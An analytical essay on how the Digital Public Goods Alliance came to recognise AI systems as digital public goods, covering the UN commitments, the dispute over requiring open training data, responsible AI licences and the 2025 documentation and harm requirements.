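# The Digital Public Goods Alliance's case for recognising open AI models as digital public goods

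## The Alliance and the United Nations' commitment to open AI models

A digital public good is software, a data set, content or an AI system that anyone may use, study, change and share, and that meets certain legal and ethical conditions. The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA), an international body of governments, UN agencies, companies and non-profits, decides which products qualify. It lists them in the public DPG Registry, where governments and aid donors can look for technology they are free to adopt and adapt.

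The Alliance holds that AI systems belong on this list if their developers publish the training data as well as the program code and the trained model. In 2024, UN member states endorsed "open artificial intelligence models" as a class but did not define what makes a model open.

### Origins and definition

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. In recommendation 1B of its June 2019 report, the Panel proposed a broad alliance, including the UN, that would build a platform for sharing digital public goods, attract talent and pool data sets. The work was to support the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set for 2030. Norway, Sierra Leone, the UN children's fund UNICEF and the Indian think tank iSPIRT founded the Alliance later that year.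 The UN web page *Promoting open-source solutions for a more equitable world* presents it as a response to the Panel's recommendation.

Recommendation 1B did not mention AI, but a footnote in the UN Secretary-General's follow-up report, *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020), defines digital public goods as open-source software, "open artificial intelligence models", and open data, standards and content. To qualify, they must respect privacy, comply with national and international law, follow best practice and do no harm. The definition appeared two and a half years before the release of ChatGPT. The report's example of AI in use was analysing large data sets to detect outbreaks of disease.

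The Alliance has since changed the wording. Its *DPG Application FAQs* refer to "AI systems" instead of AI models, no longer list open standards as a separate category, and say that a product must help to attain the SDGs. An AI system includes the trained model and the data, code and interfaces around it, so the newer term covers more of what a developer would have to publish.

*Assessing data infrastructure* (Dodds, 2022) counted 87 recognised digital public goods and 651 nominees as of February 2022. By November 2026 the Digital Public Goods Alliance had 60 members and 259 products on its Registry. Kenya, Kazakhstan, the French Inria Foundation and the digital infrastructure centre CDPI had just joined. Members commit to specific activities. Kenya, for example, pledged to nominate at least two home-grown products.

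### The Standard and the review

A product qualifies if it passes all nine indicators of the DPG Standard. The Alliance distilled them from a list of 51 that it had used to assess software and materials for teaching young children to read, and the first version, in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Setting a standard for digital public goods*, already admitted AI models. In outline, the indicators are:

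1. **SDG relevance.** The product contributes to at least one of the goals.
2. **Open licence.** The owner has released it under a licence that the Alliance accepts.
3. **Clear ownership.** An identifiable person or organisation holds the rights.
4. **Platform independence.** Any closed component that the product needs has a workable open alternative.
5. **Documentation.** A stranger with the right skills could install and run it.
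6. **Data extraction.** Users can get non-personal data out in a format that no single company controls.
7. **Privacy and law.** The product complies with the laws that apply to it.
8. **Standards and best practices.** It follows the accepted ones in its field.
9. **No harm by design.** Its makers have taken steps on data security, illegal content and harassment.

AI systems face further requirements, which the Alliance adopted in 2025.

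Under the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Review Policy*, only a product's owner can now put it forward, although third parties could still do so in 2022. Two reviewers check the application against every indicator, sometimes with advice from an outside expert, and may ask the owner for clarification. The DPGA Secretariat, the Alliance's staff body, then decides. A product that fails one indicator is ineligible, but its owner can fix the fault and apply again. The Alliance's *About Digital Public Goods* reports 46 new recognitions in 2025 and 265 applications in one year, which suggests that many applicants fail or wait a long time.

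Recognition lasts one year. The Secretariat then reviews the product against the current version of the Standard and removes it from the Registry if it falls short or its owner does not reply. When the Digital Public Goods Alliance (2025) added six requirements on privacy and data security, it applied them to new applicants immediately and to existing digital public goods at their next annual review.

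The procedure has two limits that matter for AI. First, reviewers depend on what owners report about their own products. They can check a licence or documentation themselves, but they are less able to verify a statement about how a developer prevents harm. Second, they assess only the design of the core product. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* excludes local implementations from the review. A hospital that installs a listed diagnostic system therefore knows that the system's licence, documentation and design passed, but still has to find out whether it works on the hospital's own patients.

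### Weights, training data and the economist's public good

Openness is simpler for ordinary software than for AI. Programmers write software as source code, and anyone with the code and a licence to use it can see how the program works and change it. An open licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the work without asking the owner first.

The core of an AI model is a set of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces. A large model has billions of weights, which come from training rather than being written by hand. Developers first choose an architecture, the layout of the model's calculations, and then run a program (the training code) on a large collection of text, images or other examples (the training data). The program compares the model's output with the examples and adjusts the weights slightly, repeating this an enormous number of times.

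A developer can publish any of these parts and keep back the rest. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the other parts. With the weights and some code to run them, people can use the model on their own machines and train it further on their own examples, for instance in a language it handles badly. They cannot see what the model learned from without the training data, and to rebuild it from scratch they would need the training code as well.

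Economists use "public good" more narrowly than the Alliance does, for a good that is non-rival (one person's use leaves no less for others) and non-excludable (nobody can keep others from using it). Street lighting is a common example. Since people benefit whether or not they pay, private firms have little reason to supply enough of it, and governments usually step in. United Nations University's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) begins its account of the concept with this theory, then turns to digital commons and open-source software.

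Downloadable weights come close to the economist's definition of a public good. Copying them takes nothing away from those who already have them. Their owner can exclude people at first by keeping the weights secret or attaching conditions, but nobody can recall the copies once they are on thousands of computers under an open licence. Computing power doesn't fit the definition, because a processor has a fixed capacity, so one user's work leaves less for the next, and its owner can turn away anyone who does not pay. Access to the machines needed to run large models is very unequal, and a country may have a free copy of a model that it is unable to run.

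The label "digital public good" may therefore not match the economic concept of a public good. Most economists would consider weights that anyone may copy a public good, but the weights would still fail the Standard if their owner could not show a connection with the SDGs. A system could also pass all nine indicators but need hardware that few of its intended users have.

### The Alliance's argument for including AI

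The Alliance makes its general case mainly in its *Inputs for FFD Elements Paper* (2024), a contribution to UN negotiations on financing for development, and in a statement by its AI lead, Gimpel (2026), in *Beyond Openness*.

1. **Access.** A government can take over an open system that has worked elsewhere and need not pay for a new one.
2. **Local adaptation.** An open licence permits changes, so people can fit the system to their own language, laws and equipment.
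3. **Independence from vendors.** A government with its own copy is less exposed to a supplier that raises prices or withdraws the product.
4. **Accountability.** Outsiders can inspect an open system and hold those who build and use it to account.
5. **Public money.** Funds spent on an open system pay for something that every country can reuse, while funds spent on closed ones often buy the same thing several times over.

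AI systems should be eligible as digital public goods, and governments and donors that want AI to serve the public interest should favour systems that qualify.

Most of the evidence for these premises concerns ordinary software. The 2024 paper cites Covid-19 tracking, vaccine certificates, digital identity and payment systems, and discusses AI only in one short paragraph near the end. The analogy with AI is reasonable but incomplete. A local programmer with a modest server can adapt a vaccination register, but a ministry adapting a large AI model also needs specialised processors, suitable data and people who know how to train it. The arguments about access and adaptation therefore apply fully only to models small enough for local resources. Gimpel accepts much of this. She recommends "frugal AI", meaning small, specialised models that are trained on local data and run on cheap hardware,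 and adds that such models can meet the Standard's openness requirements more easily. This makes the case more credible but narrower, since it fits a tool for recognising crop diseases better than a general-purpose assistant.

The claim about vendors also needs qualifying, because a government that stops paying for a closed model may instead rent computers from a large cloud company. It would still be dependent, though this kind of dependence is easier to leave. Open Future's *Democratizing AI* (2024), a policy brief in favour of AI systems as digital public goods, concedes that concentrated power over markets and infrastructure holds open AI back. Gimpel likewise warns that large technology companies may gain more from open resources than local developers do. She also states that open models cost governments less at scale than paid access to closed ones, but gives no figures.

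Accountability depends on what the developer has opened. An inspector who has only the weights can test how a model behaves but can seldom explain why, because the weights are billions of numbers that reveal little about the data used to train it. The premise therefore raises the question of training data.

Of the arguments for open software, the one about public money applies best to AI. Companies are unlikely to have built a speech-recognition model for a language with few speakers, and if a donor pays for one, the first country loses nothing when a second copies it. That is a good reason to open what the public has paid for. A government still has to decide whether to spend money on AI at all, and Gimpel herself cautions against treating AI as the default solution.

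### What UN bodies have endorsed

The 2020 Roadmap is a non-binding report by the Secretary-General. In it, he called on governments, companies and the UN system to promote open technologies, including open AI models, and asked the Alliance to keep working closely with similar initiatives. The General Assembly later took up the same list in a resolution on information technology for development. The text, as reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *A UN resolution in favor of ICTs for Sustainable Development*, only encourages the use of digital public goods, which "may include" open AI models.

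The Global Digital Compact has more political weight, because governments negotiated it line by line. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, reports that they adopted it by consensus in September 2024, after voting 143 to 7 to set aside a late amendment. Paragraph 14 recognises that digital public goods, including open AI models, help societies to direct technology to their own needs. In paragraph 17(a), the states commit to "develop, disseminate and maintain" safe and secure open technologies, including "open artificial intelligence models", by 2030.

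This is a political promise, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are not treaties. Paragraph 17(a) sets no number of models, no budget and no penalty, and it lets each government decide what its part is. Paragraph 17(e) contains a separate promise of money for digital public goods in general. Gimpel quotes the Compact as promising investment in digital public goods "including" open AI models, but the adopted commitments contain no such sentence. A reader can reach that meaning only by combining paragraph 17(e) with the definition in paragraph 14.

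UN agencies have so far reported modest activity under paragraph 17(a). *Digital public goods and digital public infrastructure*, a list by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes UNICEF's seat on the Alliance's board and its support for the Registry, the Standard and the Alliance's expert communities. The only other entries for the paragraph cover the UN staff pension fund's part in two internet forums, on blockchain and on cybersecurity. No entry names an AI model. Open models are still on the UN's agenda, since a UN questionnaire for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance offered open-source software, open data and open AI models as one of the priorities that respondents could choose. CCG and GNI (2026), an Indian research centre and an international human rights network, answered the questionnaire in May 2026.

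The UN Open Source Principles are eight guidelines that a network of UN technology chiefs adopted for the UN's own technology work. They include making projects open by default, contributing to other people's projects and providing documentation. Outside organisations may endorse them. The principles place no duty on states and set no test for AI models.

### The Alliance's part in the Compact

The Alliance campaigned for the Compact to mention digital public goods, and the final text does. The public record gives little evidence that the Alliance also supplied the words on AI. The United Nations' *Contributions to the online consultations on the Global Digital Compact*, a list of papers from 2022 and 2023, includes one from UNICEF and none from the Alliance, though the Alliance may have taken part in other ways. In March 2024 the Alliance's Secretariat protested that the outline of the Compact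 left out digital public goods. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Co-shaping our Digital Future* (2024) urged supporters to ask for a commitment to "promote digital public goods and digital public infrastructure for inclusive development". The appeal mentioned AI systems in passing, but the wording it proposed for the Compact did not.

References to AI were added to the compact in stages. The zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, from April 2024, did not mention AI models in its section on digital public goods, but it had a clause recognising "the digital public goods standard" as an aid to investment. In May, *Global Digital Compact*, Rev. 1 (2024), added AI models to paragraph 14 and dropped that clause. In June, *Global Digital Compact*, Rev. 2 (2024), added AI systems to the commitment in paragraph 17(a). As late as 11 July, *GDC Rev 3* (2024) still did not use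 the wording of the Secretary-General's 2020 definition of digital public goods. The adopted paragraph 14 follows that definition almost word for word, but requires compliance only with international law, not domestic law.

The Roadmap is therefore the most likely source of the final wording. It is unclear who proposed returning to it. Colombia, Estonia, Mexico, Norway and Singapore had pressed for digital public goods during the talks, as had the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries. Norway is also a founder of the Alliance, so the countries' campaign is hard to separate from the Alliance's. In its October 2024 paper, the Alliance credits the countries' "consistent advocacy".

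### Endorsing a class and approving a model

UN member states have backed a kind of technology but have not approved any particular AI system, and the Compact creates no procedure for doing so. The Secretariat grants a place on the Registry after a review by two people who rely largely on the owner's account. UNICEF's seat on the board ties the Alliance to the UN but does not make a listing a UN decision. The governments would have formally recognised a digital public goods standard if the clause on it had been kept. The adopted commitments mention neither the Alliance nor its nine indicators.

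They also do not explain the word "open". *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* (Gimpel and Mirón Torres, 2026) acknowledges on the Alliance's behalf that there is no global consensus on what openness in AI means. A company that releases only its model's weights can claim to be helping to fulfil paragraph 17(a), and nothing in the paragraph contradicts that claim. The demand for open training data is the Alliance's own, so the Alliance has to justify it with its own reasons.

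## The 2023–2024 expert group and the dispute over training data

The Alliance required open training data before the Compact existed, and developers soon questioned the rule. In November 2022, iperdomo asked whether the data behind a model had to be open too, in a post titled *Sources of Open AI models must also be open?* (2022) on GitHub, the website where the Alliance discusses changes to its Standard. The post gave two real examples. One was a speech-recognition model trained on children's voices, where parents would have to consent before anyone could publish the recordings. The other concerned models that used Google search statistics and NASA data for which no open substitute existed.

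The replies were divided. One commenter doubted that a model could count as openly licensed if its training data was proprietary. Another described a candidate that relied on MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records that people may use only after taking a training course. In May 2023 Ricardo Mirón Torres of the Secretariat said that the rules at the time required developers to release their training data under an approved open licence, and that the Alliance expected them to train only on such data.

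By then the Alliance and UNICEF had convened a community of practice to advise on AI systems. Its more than 50 members included staff of UN agencies, universities, Google, Creative Commons and the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. The group could only make recommendations. The Standard Council, which decides on changes to the DPG Standard, did not have to follow them.

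### From models to systems, and to degrees of openness

In August 2023, the Digital Public Goods Alliance published the group's first paper, *Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*. The paper widened the subject from AI models to whole AI systems, and so covered the data as well as the weights.

The paper kept the existing rule that training and test data must carry open licences, as an interim measure while there was "no formal definition of open-source AI". The group expected many products to fail this requirement, some because privacy law prevented publication of their data. It also wrote that access to sensitive data sets must be limited and managed, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the data be open to all.

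In October 2023 the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Exploring a Gradient Approach to the Openness of AI System Components* proposed a different minimum standard of openness for each part of an AI system: code, model and data. Training code and the code for running the model had to be fully open source. The weights and architecture could carry either an open licence or one that forbids harmful uses. The proposal was most lenient on data. A developer who could not publish the full set could offer a sample, artificial data modelled on the original, or access to the data on the developer's own servers. Data under a licence that restricts its use was also acceptable.

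The group defended this leniency by arguing that training data is not equivalent to source code, because nobody can recreate a model from the data alone, and that few organisations could afford to repeat the training anyway. It added that people who test a model for safety need its weights and architecture, but can learn what they need about the data without having all of it. The group also saw that owners might use the concession to withhold data they could have published, and it had not yet found a way to prevent this.

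### Two definitions of open AI

While the group was meeting, two other organisations were working on the same problem, and it used both results.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024, after two years of work. Under the definition, anyone must be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make this possible, the developer has to provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and what the OSI calls "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

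How much training data a developer must release depends on the data's legal status. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four kinds of data. Developers must share data that they may lawfully redistribute. They must list where to find data that is publicly viewable or that others can obtain, possibly for a fee. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail for a hospital to assemble a data set with the same structure from its own patients.

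Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI, illustrates how the Alliance's rule differs from the Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) definition of open source AI. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, a large public collection of text, and released the code and weights. The Pile's hosts took it down after an allegation of copyright infringement. The OSI's *Explaining the concept of Data information* nevertheless counted Pythia as open source AI under a draft of the definition, since others could still follow the published account and replace the missing texts with similar ones. Volunteers who tested the definition also passed Pythia, though the OSI does not treat their results as certification. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a contributor to the OSI's forum asked, "what's Pythia-7B today?" It would fail a rule that required all training data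 to be openly licensed and available.

The other yardstick was *The Model Openness Framework* (MOF; White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024). It distinguishes two things that the word "open" tends to blur: completeness (how many parts of a model the developer has released) and openness (whether the licences let others reuse those parts freely). It lists 17 components and sorts releases into three classes.

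- **Class III, Open Model:** the architecture, final weights, test results and basic documentation, including a summary of the data.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of this plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the data used to test it.
- **Class I, Open Science:** all of this plus the training data, the code that prepared it, a research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

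The group placed the OSI's definition at around Class II. Class I is closer to the Alliance's rule, but it allows raw training data under any licence or none, so a researcher could inspect the data without having the right to republish it. The Alliance's rule is stricter than both because it requires an open licence for all the data.

### The recommendations and the Council's choice

The group sent its recommendations to the Standard Council in August 2024. Gimpel explains in *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* why the group gave up the graded approach. A product either is or is not a digital public good, so reviewers need a yes-or-no test. The Standard is also meant to help people put technology to use, whereas the upper classes of the MOF reflect the aims of open science. The group proposed passing any system that met the OSI's definition,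 which was still a draft. Some members also wanted developers to use the MOF to document the openness of each component.

*Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, a policy report published in November 2024, still argued for treating openness as a spectrum. With a scale, buyers can see what is missing from a release, and developers get credit for opening one more part. A single threshold is easier to apply and makes it harder for companies to call a model open source when they have released only its weights. The group and the Council went on to set that threshold in different places.

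The group asked developers to release as much training data as possible. It said those who could not publish everything should release the parts they could, provide a sample or artificial data, or explain how to apply for access to the rest. The members did not fully agree on this. Many stressed the importance of open data, and there were concerns that a system without it could not be "truly open" and that the Alliance would lose a chance to press for more.

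The Council sided with those who wanted to require all the training data. On 29 October 2024, the day after the OSI published its definition, the Alliance's chief executive, Nordhaug (2024), announced in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* that the Council would propose "to continue requiring open training data". Nordhaug presented the proposal as informed by the group's recommendations and did not mention that it went further than they did. The interim rule of 2023 was supposed to apply until a formal definition of open-source AI existed, but the Alliance kept it after the OSI published one.

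The Council posted its proposal on GitHub on 5 November 2024 for four weeks of public comment and adopted the requirement in 2025. Mirón Torres later wrote that the Council had carefully considered the views it received, but he did not describe them. The earlier GitHub discussion is therefore better evidence of what developers thought of the rule.

### Testing the Alliance's reasons

Nordhaug's main argument is that digital public goods differ from other open-source products in three respects (SDG relevance, platform independence and harm prevention) and that training data is needed "for those reasons". She does not explain how each depends on the data, and the argument is stronger for some than for others.

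The case for requiring open training data is weakest for SDG relevance. A tool that detects tuberculosis on X-rays serves the health goal whether or not the X-rays it was trained on are public. The data would help a ministry judge whether the tool suits its population, but a good description of the patients could often do the same. Nordhaug may have a broader benefit in mind, since she also wants to know how much people in poorer countries value open training data for building their own systems. Published data would certainly help them, which is a reason to fund open data, but a system trained on closed data can still be relevant to the goals.

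The platform independence indicator provides more support for the rule, though it is less strict. Under the Digital Public Goods Alliance's 2021 wording, a closed component is acceptable if users can switch to an open alternative without significant changes. Users of a model need its training data, or something like it, only to rebuild the model. If training data is a dependency, as the group suggested in October 2023, a developer should be able to pass by showing that open data would produce a comparable model. This is close to what the OSI asks for.

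Harm prevention is the best of the three reasons. Someone who has the data can search it for private details, illegal material and groups of people it leaves out, and may find problems that tests of the finished model would miss. White and colleagues also argue that outsiders cannot properly evaluate a model released without its training data. The group's earlier point that testers mainly need the weights is true of many safety tests, but not of tests for faults that are visible only in the data. However, publishing data for inspection can itself cause harm, for example by making medical records available to everyone.

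In a separate argument, Nordhaug feared that a more permissive rule for AI would undermine open data as a category of digital public good. *Enhancing the Openness and Usability of Digital Public Goods* (Taneja, 2024) announced that from September 2024 the Alliance would recognise a data set only if all of it carried an open licence. Logins and registration were acceptable if they did not discriminate between users. Under a more permissive rule for AI, a model trained on a data set that was nine-tenths open could be listed even though the data set itself could not, so the data set's owner would have less reason to open the remaining tenth.

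This is a real concern about incentives, but the inconsistency is less clear. People who download a data set want to reuse it and may break the law by accident if part of it is closed, whereas people who download a model do not receive its training data. The group made this distinction in 2023, when it proposed treating training data as something a system depends on rather than as a product in its own right.

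The strict rule also has two practical advantages. Nordhaug wrote that the Standard might become more permissive once the Alliance understood the available tools for governing data. Starting with the strict rule is safer because relaxing it later would not remove any listed product, while tightening a looser rule would remove some at their next annual review. The strict rule is also easier to check. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward* pointed out that openness in AI requires someone to assess individual systems, and the OSI has said that it will not do so. Under a looser rule, the Alliance's reviewers would have had to judge whether a description was detailed enough for an expert to build an equivalent model. They can much more easily verify that a data set is online under an open licence.

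### Data that developers cannot publish

Health care is the hardest case for the rule. On GitHub, a University of Tartu lecturer with the username jaanli described how staff and students in Estonia had retrained ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text, in Estonian. Estonia had 414 residents of African descent in 2011, so its doctors see few patients with conditions such as sickle cell anaemia, which is more common among people of African ancestry. A large American study holds the records of up to 78,040 Black participants. American hospitals cannot send such records to Estonia, but a model trained on them could make some of the knowledge they contain available there. The example shows how an open model can be useful when its training data cannot be shared, though the lecturer gave no evidence that ClinicalBERT had improved anyone's treatment.

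The rule keeps such a model off the Registry but does not stop a hospital from using it. The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' freedom to control their software, makes a similar distinction. In a statement quoted by the OSPO Alliance (2025), it says it would call a system trained on personal medical data "nonfree" but accepts that using it could be "ethically excusable". This position is coherent for a campaign group but more awkward for the Digital Public Goods Alliance, whose Registry exists to steer governments and donors towards useful products.

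Copyright can also prevent developers from publishing training data. All Things Open noted that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining allow developers to train on some protected works but not to redistribute them. The law also varies between countries. According to the OSI, the Pile appears to be legal to share in Japan, while its status in the European Union is unclear. Developers of models for small languages are particularly affected because they often have to collect text from the web. The undated working notes *Digital Public Goods Alliance feedback* warn that such collection usually disregards privacy and that its copyright status is also uncertain.

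Indigenous communities may have the legal right to publish their data and still not want to. If they release recordings of their language under an open licence, they can no longer decide who uses the recordings, and companies can sell products based on them and return nothing to the speakers. The 2023 discussion paper described this danger and cited the CARE principles, a set of guidelines on Indigenous peoples' authority over their data.

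In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, expert group members Tarkowski and Warso (2024) had proposed an intermediate arrangement in which communities manage training data as a commons, a shared resource with rules that protect it from commercial capture. In January 2025, Open Future's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (2025) added proposals for trusted intermediaries and for ways rights holders could signal which uses they allow. Such schemes would give developers lawful training data, but a system that used restricted-access data would still fail the Alliance's test.

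The remaining objection is that very few systems could qualify. In *Training data access*, a contributor to the OSI's forum predicted that an open-data rule would leave few models beyond "toy examples" and research projects, since nobody could train a capable language model entirely on freely licensed material. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* names only OLMo, Pythia and the LLM360 models as fully open, and the OSI thought even OLMo's data had legal problems like those of the Pile. Openly licensed data is also scarce. White and colleagues cite a finding that 72% of the data sets on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, had no licence.

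These examples mostly concern large language models. A team building a tool to recognise crop diseases can photograph the leaves itself and publish the pictures. The rule therefore does less damage to the small, specialised systems that the Alliance favours, except in fields such as health, where even a small system may need private data. Nordhaug accepted that fewer systems might qualify, and the Alliance's *Open data for public interest AI* calls for tools and funding to increase the supply of open training data. That would help with crops and languages, but it would not make patient records publishable. In June 2026 Gimpel and Mirón Torres conceded that some "genuinely useful systems" still fell short for this reason.

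### Responsible AI licences

A responsible AI licence (RAIL) lets people copy, run and adapt a model but forbids certain uses. Anyone who shares the model, even in modified form, must pass on the same prohibitions. Such licences seem to suit an organisation that requires its products to do no harm by design. According to Ecosyste.ms' *DPGAlliance/DPG-Standard issues and pull requests*, a contributor proposed in 2022 that the Alliance accept similar "ethical source" licences for software. In October 2023 the expert group was ready to accept RAILs under the heading of "ethical openness", but by August 2024 it had decided against them.

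Its members had three objections to the licences. They contradict the basic open-source freedom to use a work for any purpose. They are hard to enforce, because developers cannot see what people do with a copy on their own machines. And a developer who has attached a list of forbidden uses may feel that this is enough and neglect making the model safer.

The argument for use restrictions is that nobody can recall published weights, so a licence is one of the few means of influence a developer has left. Fraudsters will ignore it, but hospitals, ministries and large companies generally try to keep to their contracts, and a prohibition gives their lawyers a reason to stop a harmful project. The restrictions can also leave a project largely open. In *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, a forum contributor gave the example of BigScience, the research collaboration behind the language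 model BLOOM. BigScience placed the weights under a RAIL but released most of the rest under an ordinary open licence, so anyone with enough computing power could train a model free of the restrictions. A company that publishes only unrestricted weights gives researchers much less to study.

The Alliance has not always insisted on freedom of use either. The 2021 version of its Standard accepted educational and other content under licences that bar commercial use.

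The objection about false reassurance is the weakest, because the Alliance could require a risk assessment as well as a licence, and the group did recommend such an assessment. Enforcement is a more serious problem. If the licence seldom stops people who mean harm, it mainly restricts those who obey it. A clause against medical uses, for instance, could keep a clinic from adapting a model that would help its patients. A government that combined several such models would also have to comply with several different lists of prohibitions. The OSI's definition, which the group chose, left little room for an exception anyway, because it requires permission to use a system for any purpose.

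## The 2025 requirements for AI systems and which systems meet them

On 21 May 2025 the Alliance announced that it was accepting applications for AI systems under its revised Standard. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025) sets out what a developer has to publish and on what terms. Its definition of an AI system, which follows the OECD's, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, or generates text, images or sound, for goals set by people. A small program that detects tuberculosis on X-rays must therefore meet the same requirements as a large language model.

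### Components and licences

| Component | What the developer must publish | Accepted terms |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All data sets used to train, validate and test the system | A licence that conforms to the Open Definition |
| Training code | The code for preparing the data and for training, validating and testing the model | A licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI) |
| Other code | The code for running the model, with supporting libraries and tools | An OSI-approved licence |
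| Architecture | The type of model, its layers and its structure | An OSI-approved licence |
| Weights | The weights and other parameters, including training settings | Terms that conform to the Open Source Definition |

Developers use validation data to compare versions of a model during training, and test data to measure the finished one.

The Open Definition sets out what counts as open for data and content, as the Open Source Definition does for software. Under both, anyone may use a work for any purpose, including commercial ones, though the owner may ask for credit or require altered versions to stay open. Photographs under a non-commercial Creative Commons licence therefore fail, and so do weights under a responsible AI licence. The requirement for weights is slightly looser than for code, because the licence must grant the usual open-source freedoms but doesn't need OSI approval.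 This allows licences written specifically for weights, which is useful because ordinary software licences refer to source code and so fit weights poorly.

The data requirement may also cover data that a team did not collect. Few small teams train a model from scratch. A team that wants to recognise crop diseases will often take a general image model and train it further on its own photographs of leaves. Read literally, a rule that all data used in the system must be open also covers the images used to train the general model, which the team may be unable to obtain. Publishing the leaf photographs would then not be enough. Mirón Torres does not address this case, although the Alliance favours small adapted models.

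He describes the requirements as compatible with Class I of the Model Openness Framework, but the two differ on more than data licences. Class I includes a research paper and weights saved at intermediate stages of training, whereas the Alliance treats the paper as optional and does not list intermediate weights.

### Documentation and harm

Developers must also supply two descriptive documents. They may use any template, or put the information in a document they already have, as long as it covers the minimum contents:

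- **Datasheet, for the data:** name, version, date, maker and uses; where the data came from, how it is structured, its quality and its limits; the number and format of the examples, with any labels and any division into training and test sets; and how the developer collected, cleaned and labelled it.
- **Model card, for the model:** name, version, date, developer and contact details; intended uses and users, and uses for which the model is unsuitable; the main performance results; and known weaknesses, ways of failing and possible biases.

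Some of the optional items could be more useful to a buyer than the required ones. The Alliance's guide to the documentation indicator, *5. Documentation*, lets developers omit separate results for different groups of people, estimates of uncertainty, and details of consent to use the data. The developer of a diagnostic tool could therefore report good average accuracy in its model card without mentioning much worse results on dark skin.

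The requirements on harm should bring out some of what the model card omits. The Alliance based them on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, and they have five headings:

1. **Proportionality.** How the system affects people, especially vulnerable groups, whom the developer consulted and what principles it followed.
2. **Bias and fairness.** How the developer assessed fairness, what thresholds it set, and how it monitors and reduces bias.
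3. **Risks and harms.** Validation tests, possible misuse and unintended uses, ethical questions and guardrails.
4. **Mitigations.** Checks on accuracy and quality, measures for robustness and security, and arrangements for oversight and control.
5. **Transparency.** How far the developer can explain the model's decisions, what it tells users, and whether it labels AI-generated content.

Developers have to describe what they did about each of these, but the Alliance sets no pass mark, such as a maximum error rate or a permitted gap between groups. A single figure would make little sense for both a plant identifier and a tuberculosis test. Without a pass mark, reviewers have to judge whether a developer's measures are adequate, and two reviewers could reasonably disagree.

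### What the Council changed

The Standard Council was stricter than the expert group about training data but more lenient about most of the documentation. Gimpel reported in 2024 that the group had wanted four safety and environmental documents to be compulsory. The council did not make any of them compulsory in the form proposed.

| Item | The group's proposal | Position since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
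| Training data | As much as possible | All of it required |
| AI risk assessment | Required | Information under five headings required; fuller assessment recommended |
| Responsible use guide | Required | Not listed as a separate document; the model card must state suitable and unsuitable uses |
| Safety-by-design plan | Required | Not listed as a separate document; developers report guardrails and mitigations |
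| Carbon estimate for training | Required | Optional entry in the model card |

The Alliance's accounts differ on whether the risk assessment is required. The documentation guide, in a copy from August 2025, lists it among the required documents. In June 2026, Gimpel and Mirón Torres called model cards and datasheets "mandatory" but the risk assessment "recommended". The most likely explanation is in the original announcement, where Mirón Torres made information under the five headings a minimum requirement and only encouraged developers to use more comprehensive frameworks. On that reading, a developer must address risk, but a few paragraphs in the model card are enough.

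The responsible use guide is the most serious loss among the items the Council did not take up. A hospital that adopts a listed system has to work out for itself how to introduce it safely, and a guide from the developer would have helped. The hospital can learn what the system is for from a line in a model card about intended use, but not how to train staff or what to do when the system is wrong.

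The group itself made a good argument for a less demanding list. Small teams have little time for paperwork, and compulsory documents favour applicants who can pay someone to write them. The group also doubted its own carbon proposal. The same training run produces more emissions on a coal-fired grid than on a renewable one, and older hardware, which poorer developers are more likely to have, usually wastes more energy. The group suggested also considering energy use in both training and running the model. The published lists do not include this, although the energy needed to run a model is probably what a ministry with a tight electricity budget most needs to know.

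The group had also asked the Secretariat to provide templates so that applications would be comparable. The Alliance instead accepts any format and links to examples. This is easier for developers who already have a model card, but it makes it harder for governments to compare systems.

United Nations University compared the group's 2023 discussion paper with its 2024 recommendations and found that user participation, which the paper had treated as part of responsible AI, was no longer a distinct requirement. The final rules partly restore it by including engagement with stakeholders under the proportionality heading, but they do not require developers to set up the continuous user feedback that the paper described.

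### Who checks the evidence

AI systems go through the same two-reviewer procedure as other products. This works well enough for much of an AI application, since a reviewer can easily check whether the data and training code are online and whether the model card covers the required points.

It is much harder to establish that the published data set includes all the data the developer used. A developer could leave out troublesome data, and the remaining files would still look complete. The surest check would be to train the model again and compare the results, which is feasible for a small image classifier but very expensive for a large language model. Bias tests are also hard to verify, because the requirements call for an account of the tests but do not provide for anyone else to repeat them.

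The expert group saw this problem early. According to United Nations University, the group preferred public verification to self-declaration in its 2023 paper, but the later recommendations included no way to achieve this and left "the credibility problem of self-reporting" unresolved. The 2025 rules did not create an independent test either.

Public scrutiny can partly substitute for a stronger review. In an early version of the Standard, from 2021, the Digital Public Goods Alliance committed to displaying candidates' documentation on GitHub, where anyone could examine it. Open training data strengthens this scrutiny, so the strict data rule makes up for some of the review's weakness if someone outside the Alliance has the time and a reason to look.

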